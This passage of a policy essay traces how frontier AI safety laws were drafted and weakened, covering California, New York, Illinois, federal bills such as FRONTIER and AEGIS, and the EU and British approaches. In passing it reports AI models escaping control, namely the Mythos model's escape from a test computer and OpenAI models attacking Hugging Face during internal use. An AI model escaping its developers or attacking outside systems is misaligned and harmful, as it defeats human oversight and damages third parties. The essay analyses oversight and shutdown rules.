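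The reporting deadline is more suggestive, because SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report most serious incidents, the same limit Anthropic had requested unsuccessfully a year earlier. The limit is 24 hours when people are in imminent danger. The overall design also resembles Anthropic's 2024 proposal, in which companies write their own plans and the state punishes them for ignoring or misrepresenting those plans. But SB 53 is milder than that proposal because it leaves out liability after a catastrophe. Anthropic had warned in 2024 that with transparency alone "companies can declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little but public disapproval. SB 53 penalises companies that break their own plans but does little about plans that are weak to begin with.

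The political magazine City & State New York (2025) writes that SB 53 passed after significant changes "at the behest of" powerful AI developers. Unlike Anthropic's letter of July 2024, neither that remark nor Chris Lehane's claim that OpenAI had improved the bill links a company to a particular clause.

Two of the missing provisions looked more important by the summer of 2026. Stephen Casper, who studies AI safety at Harvard, told Mother Jones that nobody outside the companies knows whether they could completely shut down their leading models in an emergency, and that he knew of no "fire drill". SB 1047 would have required them to have that ability. The bill's first version would probably also have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face to the state, because its definition of an incident included any "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that a model carried out without a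 user's request. By June 2024, before Anthropic's letter, the Assembly committee had narrowed the definition to incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores. An industry super PAC later spent millions to keep Bores out of Congress. The sponsors' version required developers to adopt safety plans before releasing a model, review them every year, and report incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

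Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a complete rewrite that City & State New York describes as nearly identical to SB 53. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill if legislators refused the rewrite, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Legislators won back some provisions in negotiations. Hochul then signed the original bill in December on condition that legislators amend it in the new year, a common arrangement in New York. The state Senate approved the amendments 58–1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), and she signed them on 27 March 2026.

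The final law cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. Its main duties now depend on a developer's revenue instead of computing power, with the same $500 million threshold as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A new lab with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue would be exempt from those duties, however dangerous its models were. Legislators kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, and the law creates a state office to receive the reports. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) adds that New York's law goes further than California's in requiring developers to disclose who owns them.

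Hochul required the changes. She wrote in her approval memo that she was signing "on the basis of this agreement", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The companies' influence is less certain. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that she proposed the changes after the technology industry lobbied, but this doesn't show that she proposed them because of the lobbying. She could also defend her text on its merits, since matching California's rules reduces paperwork for companies that operate in both states. But the text she copied had already been through a year and a half of bargaining with the industry in California, so companies could benefit in New York from concessions they had won there.

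### Illinois and the return of the audit

Illinois legislators also started from the California and New York laws, but added a requirement that neither contains: large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are complying (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Otherwise the three laws are very similar, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, also called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

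The Illinois House passed the bill 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to anintent (2026), a website that cites NBC News. In WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, safety experts said the bill would be the country's leading check on the major AI companies. Its compulsory audits resemble those a California Assembly committee had proposed two years earlier, with the same start date of January 2028. The shared date may be a coincidence, and the similarity of the texts can't show which advocate or legislator revived the audit requirement.

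Illinois easily passed an audit requirement only eight months after audits were deleted from SB 53. News of the Mythos escape in April probably made outside checks easier to defend. The companies had also changed their position. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported letting third parties inspect their safety practices, Mother Jones reports. It is hard to tell whether they had been persuaded or had merely accepted that audits were coming.

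### Weaker, easier to pass, or both

Across the six main texts, the provisions that would have cost companies most disappeared, while the duty to write a safety plan survived every time:

| Text | Liability for catastrophes | Shutdown capability | Safety plan | Incident reports | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 | Yes | Required | Filed with the state | 72 hours | Optional | 10%, then 30%, of development cost |
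| SB 1047, as vetoed | Yes, judged by "reasonable care" | Required | Published | 72 hours | Annual | 10%, then 30%, of computing cost, only after harm or imminent threat |
| SB 53, 2025 | None added | No | Published | 15 days | No | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | None added | No | Published | 72 hours | No | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | None added | No | Published | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
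| Illinois, July 2026 | None added | No | Published | Required | Annual, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

Industry pressure weakened the bills. For SB 1047, the evidence is a signed request, a matching amendment and an admission by the bill's author. For SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the evidence is weaker, mainly lobbying followed by changes that the lobbyists would have liked.

It is harder to establish whether the pressure also made the bills passable. The main obstacle to both bills was the governor, not the legislature. California's legislature passed SB 1047 with liability, shutdown and audit provisions, and New York's passed the RAISE Act with the larger penalties. In New York, Hochul made weakening the bill a condition of her signature, so the concessions there did help it become law. In California, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which Wiener had already softened for the industry, then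 signed SB 53, which gave up far more. That suggests Newsom's signature also depended on concessions, but not that Wiener had to make all of them. No document shows that Newsom would have refused SB 53 if it had kept its audits for 2030.

Advocates can reasonably see this as a good bargain. California had no law of this kind in 2024, but two years later three states had one. Illinois lawmakers estimate that those states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Each law gave the next legislature a tested text to build on, which may be why Illinois could add an audit with little resistance.

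Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will run the same models everywhere. One drawback of the copying is that, unless Congress overrides the laws, the concessions Wiener made in Sacramento in 2025 will continue to set most of the rules for the whole country, including states whose legislators never debated them.

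## How the federal AI safety proposals were drafted

Congress can override state AI laws. In 2025 Republicans tried to put a ten-year moratorium on such laws into a large budget bill, without offering federal safety rules in exchange. Dario Amodei called the idea "too blunt", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium.

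The vote on the moratorium is weak evidence that senators wanted AI safety laws. The moratorium would have covered many subjects besides catastrophic risk, so a senator could oppose it without having any view on loss of control over AI.

Supporters of preemption soon tried again with the annual defence bill. Trump wanted it to block state AI laws, but his own party left the block out, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy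 Information Center, argues that a president cannot cancel state laws by himself.

The administration could still discourage states from passing new AI laws. In February it wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the state's AI safety bill and considered the bill "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

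Companies have a practical complaint about the number of state AI bills. State legislators introduced 1,134 in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. Its economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends on the association's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

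### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have set federal safety rules in exchange for a three-year override of state laws on the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how people used a model after its release. Obernolte knows the subject better than most of his colleagues. He has a master's degree from UCLA, where he studied AI before founding a video-game company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026).

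The draft ran to 269 pages, many of them about research, jobs and cybersecurity. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that it would also have given a legal basis and $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's main definitions largely follow the state laws. The journalist Rebecca Kern points out in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had helped to shape the New York and Illinois laws, so they had less reason to resist a federal version. OpenAI's Chris Lehane calls this route from state to federal law "reverse federalism".

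Most of the objections were about preemption. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the AFL-CIO, the main trade-union federation, among the draft's critics, while two technology trade groups supported it. Ted Lieu and the other leaders of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". On 16 June, 203 lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought that preemption made it worse than having no federal law.

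The sponsors then broke up the draft, because as many as eight committees would have had to consider it. Eleven bills with most of the draft's contents cleared the House Science Committee in July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The sponsors rewrote the safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July. It went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

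The preemption clause also changed. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), it covers only disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risk, but it has no expiry date. The text bars "new" state obligations, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at existing statutes like those of California, New York and Illinois. The clause would apply at once, while companies would have up to a year to publish their federal safety plans, so they could spend months with no state or federal duty to have one.

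### What FRONTIER would require

The bill gives developers more duties as they grow. Each group also has the duties of the groups above it in this table, and the money is counted over three years:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
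| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Counting spending as well as revenue narrows a gap in New York's law, which exempts well-funded labs with little revenue. But the Commerce Department could raise these thresholds, not lower them, so if engineers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

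The licensed verifiers would be independent evaluators whom the Commerce Department approves and can disqualify. They would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed the remaining risk. This is a strange test for a danger like extinction, because a verifier who expected a model to cure several major diseases might accept a risk of catastrophe that most people would refuse.

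Nobody yet has a reliable way to measure either side of that balance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly objected that the evaluations and audits in OpenAI's proposals for a federal law relied on methods that did not yet exist. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, answers that verifiers would compete to improve their methods and lose their licences if their work failed. Competition may well improve the methods, but revoking a licence after a catastrophe would be too late to prevent the harm. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they committed wilful misconduct.

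FRONTIER is better on incidents because it would require companies to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if it caused little damage. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, though the bill doesn't define the term and the company's lawyers could argue about what it means.

Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks extinction is likely, called the bill a "positive step" because it recognises that frontier AI needs dedicated oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, considers it the most promising proposal to date, partly because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law. Leaving them out also postpones the hardest technical decisions.

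### The June suspension and the power to stop a model

On 12 June, eight days after Obernolte and Trahan released their first draft, Anthropic took its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline because of US export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access resumed the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Officials could therefore already stop a leading lab's models without a new AI law.

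According to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), Lieu said the Commerce Department had awkwardly resorted to an export law because of the models' hacking abilities. He saw this as a reason to pass his AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the government the power openly. Anthropic concluded that officials should block models only after a fair and transparent evaluation.

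Both conclusions are reasonable. Officials may have had good reason to fear Mythos, which had already escaped from a test computer. But Anthropic also had reason to fear officials, because the Pentagon had banned the company in February during a dispute over military uses. A president who dislikes a lab could punish it with a broad shutdown power, or threaten to.

FRONTIER would let the Secretary of Commerce stop the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would take effect when the company received it and could last 45 days. After a further written finding, the secretary could issue a final order for 90 days and renew it. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

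The bill is also meant to prevent a repeat of what happened in June. No official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except by this procedure. An official determined to avoid the procedure might still cite a different reason, such as keeping technology from China.

Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, would give the shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security. Companies would have to report incidents and prepare responses ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete stop. They would also have to keep the technical ability to shut a model down, without which a shutdown order would be of little use. The official summary of FRONTIER doesn't mention this duty.

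### A ban, a Senate draft and a voluntary accord

These bills leave companies free to build more powerful systems until something looks dangerous. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed intervening earlier, with a 2025 bill that would make developers of the most powerful models submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. MIRI welcomed the bill as a step towards preventing extinction in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). But a test before release would come too late if a system escaped during training or internal use.

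The bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 comes closest to what the most worried advocates want. Its ban on superintelligence wouldn't require the government to show that a particular model was about to cause a catastrophe, but the ban would apply only in the United States.

In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a narrower bill, which Cruz said would address catastrophic risks such as biological and nuclear threats. Sources told Semafor in September that it was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027, and that the senators might introduce it the following week. It was still a draft in mid-October.

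Trump preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September he and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because the administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

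The accord had a timetable within weeks, faster than any bill in Congress could have produced one. But the companies will choose their auditors before the minimum standards are due, and the government has no obvious way to penalize a company that breaks a voluntary promise.

### Anthropic's AEGIS Act

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices its own bill, the AEGIS Act. The bill would require developers of the largest models to test them, publish safety plans, report major incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically examine each company and its models. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

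CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives the conditions for blocking a model:

- The model must pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage.
- The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.
- Commerce must ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to suspend the model. No other department, agency or officer could suspend one.

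An evaluator who found such an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours. The bill would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Anthropic said the draft put its own June proposals into legislative form. Those proposals also counted AI-accelerated AI development as a catastrophic risk, according to Quartz (2026), but the reported grounds for blocking a model don't include it. This is odd, since in September Amodei had named AI's growing part in building its successors as a main reason to slow down. Anthropic had also told Congress in June not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one, as The American Bazaar (2026) reports, and the critics' main complaint was that this draft wasn't rigorous.

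Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that he felt "viscerally angry" at several points while reading the draft bill. Zvi Mowshowitz, who also opposed the draft, quotes him at length. Calvin objected most to the combination of two provisions. One seemed to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model, leaving that power to the federal government alone. The other made the federal power very hard to use. The Commerce Department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer but not the harm from leaving the model running. He concluded that the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does.

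Eight states suing OpenAI had asked a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. If Calvin read the clause on state power correctly, it could have prevented such an order.

His overall conclusion is harder to assess. People in California and New York would have gained outside evaluations, which their state laws lack. Alex Bores, who co-sponsored New York's law, replied that the draft was weaker than some state laws on reporting deadlines, internal use and the types of risk covered. Calvin and Bores had both spent years on the laws that Anthropic wanted to override, so they had both expertise and a stake in the argument.

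Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic credit for proposing more than other frontier labs had. He thought its provisions on continuing audits and auditors' access to information were better than FRONTIER's. But he thought it was weaker overall, mainly because it gave the government almost no power to write detailed rules and made it much harder for the government to get an emergency shutdown. He accepted that someone who took the danger seriously might still limit those powers if they distrusted the president.

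After reading Calvin's comments, Bullock added that the lack of licensing for auditors was "kind of wild". Labs could choose whichever registered evaluator was cheapest and least demanding. This is probably the draft's worst flaw, because the government would rely on what evaluators told it when deciding whether to go to court.

The journalist Kelsey Piper suspected that Anthropic was "terrified" of giving the executive branch a flexible power to stop it. The June suspension, in which the company lost its main products for nearly three weeks, makes that plausible. It also makes Anthropic's position easier to defend, since a lab would understandably want a judge involved the next time.

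David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, had made the opposite complaint about Anthropic's ideas. In August he said Amodei and Demis Hassabis wanted a "DMV for AI", comparing their oversight plans to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted models would wait in line for tests while China pulled ahead, and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

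Sacks was talking about pre-release approval in general, two months before the draft became public. His objection doesn't fit AEGIS well, because a company could release a model without the government's approval unless a judge intervened. Capture better describes the preemption clause, which would have freed Anthropic and its competitors from state rules. Sacks was unlikely to object to that clause, since a year earlier he had accused Anthropic of causing a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied at the time that the company preferred a federal standard and had backed California's law only because Congress was slow, as The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports.

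### A $600 million cyberattack

Suppose an evaluator decides a new model would probably help criminals carry out a cyberattack costing $600 million, with no deaths or serious injuries. Under AEGIS, Commerce could not get the model suspended, because the damage would be below $1 billion. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticises the draft for ignoring harm on this scale.

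FRONTIER would give the same result. Its definition of catastrophic risk also covers only harm above 50 deaths or serious injuries, or above $1 billion in damage. The secretary could not issue an emergency order, and the licensed verifier would have no catastrophic risk to weigh against the model's benefits. A second $600 million attack would not change this, because the damage has to come from a single incident. A fall in the victim's share price would not count either.

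The evaluator's estimate would be uncertain, though. If the most likely cost was $600 million but there was a one-in-five chance of more than $1 billion, Commerce could argue that the model passed the threshold, because FRONTIER requires only a "foreseeable and material risk" of that much damage. The company would presumably bring its own expert with a lower estimate.

The two texts diverge once the expected damage is clearly above the threshold, say $1.2 billion:

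| Step | AEGIS draft | FRONTIER, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who stops the model | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The Secretary of Commerce |
| When it has to stop | After the judge agrees | When the company receives the order |
| What the company can do first | Argue against the request in court | Fix the problem or object, unless the danger is too urgent |
| When a court can review the decision | Before the model stops | After a final order, which may take several weeks |

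FRONTIER would be much safer if the attack were two days away. A judge could also act quickly, but would have to understand a technical dispute while the model was still running.

AEGIS would be safer than FRONTIER if the secretary were mistaken or acting in bad faith. FRONTIER's provisional order could last more than twice as long as the 19 days that Anthropic's models were unavailable in June, and courts could review it during that time only on constitutional grounds. The company would get a hearing, but before the department that issued the order, and Congress would get a copy of the order within three days. Requiring an independent judge to review each provisional order within, for example, 72 hours of its taking effect would remove much of this danger without delaying the shutdown.

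### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics a few days after the report. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints most of the statement. Cimino said that the company had shared the draft with a small number of offices after they asked what its proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted.

He promised new wording on preemption to make clear that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut a model down. He defended the need for a court but conceded that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the damage threshold came from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" it.

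He also pointed to changes Anthropic had already made after the summer's incidents. The draft let a court stop a lab from using a dangerous model internally and required companies to report a model that broke out and got into outside systems. The Hugging Face attack would therefore have been reportable even though it did far less than $1 billion in damage. Stricter reporting rules, measures against "evaluator shopping" and policies on the pace of development were still to come.

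These were substantial concessions, but Cimino offered no new text with them. Mowshowitz objected that the comparison with workplace safety, which Cimino had used to justify the court's role, was wrong for irreversible mistakes. He also asked why Anthropic was offering a compromise weaker than FRONTIER just before an election that was likely to strengthen the supporters of regulation. Cimino answered that some members of Congress would vote for a safety law only if it also limited regulation. That was a fair description of the Congress then sitting, but it was less persuasive after Democrats won both chambers on 3 November.

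### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

By early December Congress had passed none of these measures.

| Measure | Status | Which of the advocates' demands it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Introduced in 2025, not passed | Compulsory government testing before release, which is close to licensing |
| Great American AI Act | Draft of June 2026, since split into separate bills | Safety plans, incident reports, outside audits |
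| FRONTIER Act | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it | Safety plans, incident reports, outside audits, shutdown power |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July 2026, not passed | Incident reports, shutdown power |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Unveiled in September 2026, not passed | Licensing, a pause, a ban on superintelligence |
| Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune bill | Still a draft in October 2026 | Not yet public |
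| White House accord | Signed; first deadline is 31 December | Outside audits, voluntarily |
| AEGIS Act | Private draft; Anthropic has promised changes | Safety plans, incident reports, outside audits, shutdown by court order |

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on FRONTIER in November and a floor vote in December. Instead, on 19 November Trahan outlined a stronger version. It would make federal rules a minimum, so states could keep more protective laws. It would also let officials order a company to correct inadequate safeguards before a catastrophe was imminent, a power Fathom had asked for in July. The new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Trahan had not released the full text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

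Other Democrats want to go further. Pramila Jayapal of Washington proposes that AI companies operate under federal charters (in effect, licenses) that they must renew every ten years. Inspectors could order emergency shutdowns, and the government would test high-risk systems in isolated facilities before release. Moran and two Democrats have started an AI safety caucus with more than two dozen House members, who plan to write bills and help investigate incidents.

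Trahan's revision may satisfy many opponents of the June draft, but it removes what that draft offered the industry in return. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group that produced the $600 billion estimate, said on 1 December that the real question was whether the country would have "a harmonized national approach". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia, on the same panel, was willing to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. He objected to a three-year freeze, which was in the June draft but not in FRONTIER. A strong federal law on catastrophic risk that left other subjects to the states might therefore satisfy both men.

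The Democrats will need some Republican support. They will have 56 senators in January, four short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills. If Trump vetoed a safety bill, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republicans in the House to override the veto.

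## The European Union, Britain and Canada

Advocates took the same warnings to governments outside the United States, where companies have fewer ways to spend money on elections. Canada bans corporate donations to federal parties, Britain limits party spending on general elections, and voters don't elect the European Commission, which drafts EU laws. If campaign money were the main obstacle to AI safety laws, these governments should have acted faster than Congress. The EU did, but Britain and Canada had passed no law on frontier models by the autumn of 2026.

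### How model rules got into the EU's AI Act

The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, regulated AI according to its use. It would have imposed strict duties on the maker of a tool for screening job applicants, but almost none on the developer of a general-purpose model that could do the same task and thousands of others. The Future of Life Institute objected to this gap. Member governments added a provisional section on general-purpose AI in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, and the European Parliament added binding duties for model developers to its version in June 2023.

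Leading politicians did not dismiss the risk of extinction, though it was not the main reason for these changes. In April 2023, twelve members of the Parliament, including the two in charge of the Act, answered the pause letter. They disagreed with its more alarmist statements but accepted its core message. That September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the extinction statement in her annual speech to the Parliament.

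The model rules were nearly dropped two months later, when France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The French and German governments hoped that Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring, and Germany's Aleph Alpha would catch up with the Americans. One of Mistral's advisers and shareholders, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022. Negotiators settled the matter in December.

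| Who | What they asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 | General-purpose systems should not count as high-risk by default | Granted, with separate rules for models |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Codes of conduct for models, without penalties at first | Refused; the duties are binding, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Mistral, November 2023 | Rules for applications, not for the models underneath | Mostly refused, but many open models have lighter duties |
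| Future of Life Institute | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | Granted |
| AI Now Institute and allied researchers, April 2023 | The same, with no escape through legal disclaimers | Largely granted |

The last two rows come from the extinction and ethics camps, which both wanted the same gap closed. OpenAI's request became public only because *Time* obtained the paper it sent to EU officials. Sam Altman had told an audience in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with EU rules, but withdrew the remark within days.

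### What the Act and the code require

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. Developers of such models must test and secure them, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents.

The EU's AI Act raises loss of control in a recital, one of the explanatory passages at its start, which lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves. The binding articles on models don't mention loss of control by name. The quoted phrase matches the declaration from Britain's AI Safety Summit, quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing. Governments signed that declaration only five weeks before the EU's negotiators reached their deal on the Act.

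The code of practice, published in July 2025, is much more direct. Yoshua Bengio was one of the experts who led the drafting. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that sign its safety chapter must assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

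Early drafts also required companies to assess large-scale discrimination. The drafters later moved it to a list of risks that companies need only consider, while keeping the assessment of loss of control compulsory, and rights groups protested. This outcome is one of the better examples supporting the distraction argument. It contrasts with Washington, where officials had often replaced extinction with more familiar dangers.

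OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signatories write their own safety plans and decide what level of risk is acceptable, under the Commission's supervision. The Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, so they may not cover a system that a developer is only testing internally, as OpenAI was doing when its models attacked Hugging Face.

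### Delays and reductions

The Commission began cutting back AI regulation before the rules for AI models took effect. In February 2025 it announced it would drop a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed a "digital omnibus" to delay the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring. The delay would be up to 16 months from August 2026, and longer for AI built into products.

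A week after that proposal, the lawyer Antoine Guilmain described it to a Canadian parliamentary committee (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2025). He said the EU was extending its timelines and easing the burden on smaller organisations, and that lawmakers were "still building the plane while we are flying it". He imagined a CrossFit gym owner who would need compliance assessments, written policies and human oversight to offer AI that corrects members' movements.

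That complaint is fair for rules on ordinary uses, but it has little bearing on a company training a frontier model. The omnibus did not change the start dates for model developers' duties, which had applied since August 2025, though the Commission could not fine developers under the Act until a year later. Industry pressure therefore won more concessions on everyday uses of AI than on the danger that most worries safety advocates.

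National governments also remained interested in their local companies. CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, said in September 2026 that calls for a slowdown came from "those at the top of the class", who wanted everyone behind them to slow down. On the same day, von der Leyen said she would invite the frontier labs to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to pace themselves.

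### Bletchley and the question of access

Britain's government was early to acknowledge the risk of losing control of AI. In October 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that people needn't lose sleep over it and he wouldn't rush to regulate. A week later he hosted governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park. The resulting declaration called understanding the risks "especially urgent" but created no legal duties. Sunak also launched the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models.

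Critics thought he was listening to the wrong people. Politico reported that September on the influence of advisers and researchers with ties to the labs or to effective altruism. Ian Hogarth, the investor who led the government's AI taskforce, held shares in Anthropic and agreed to dispose of his stakes in companies building such models. In a letter just before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, rights groups and individuals called it a missed opportunity and complained that it excluded the people AI was most likely to affect.

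The complaint about access was justified, since the summit's short guest list included the labs. It is less clear whether the access distorted policy. The advisers helped create a testing institute that relied on companies' voluntary cooperation, which a lab seeking to avoid regulation might like. But most safety advocates also wanted binding rules, which they didn't get.

In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee judged that existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten. It called fears about these risks exaggerated, warned against letting such fears distract from nearer problems, and urged the government not to miss out on an AI gold rush. It also asked for safeguards against regulatory capture and groupthink among officials.

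This dismissal gave reasons and dates, so unlike a joke about robots, it can turn out to be wrong. The three-year forecast has two months left. The ten-year forecast is the weaker basis for delay, because a danger that was merely unlikely before 2034 could still justify starting on a law in 2024.

### Britain's postponed bill

In August 2023 a House of Commons committee recommended a "tightly focused" AI bill that autumn, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, and warned that otherwise an election would delay any law until the end of 2025. No such law had passed by then.

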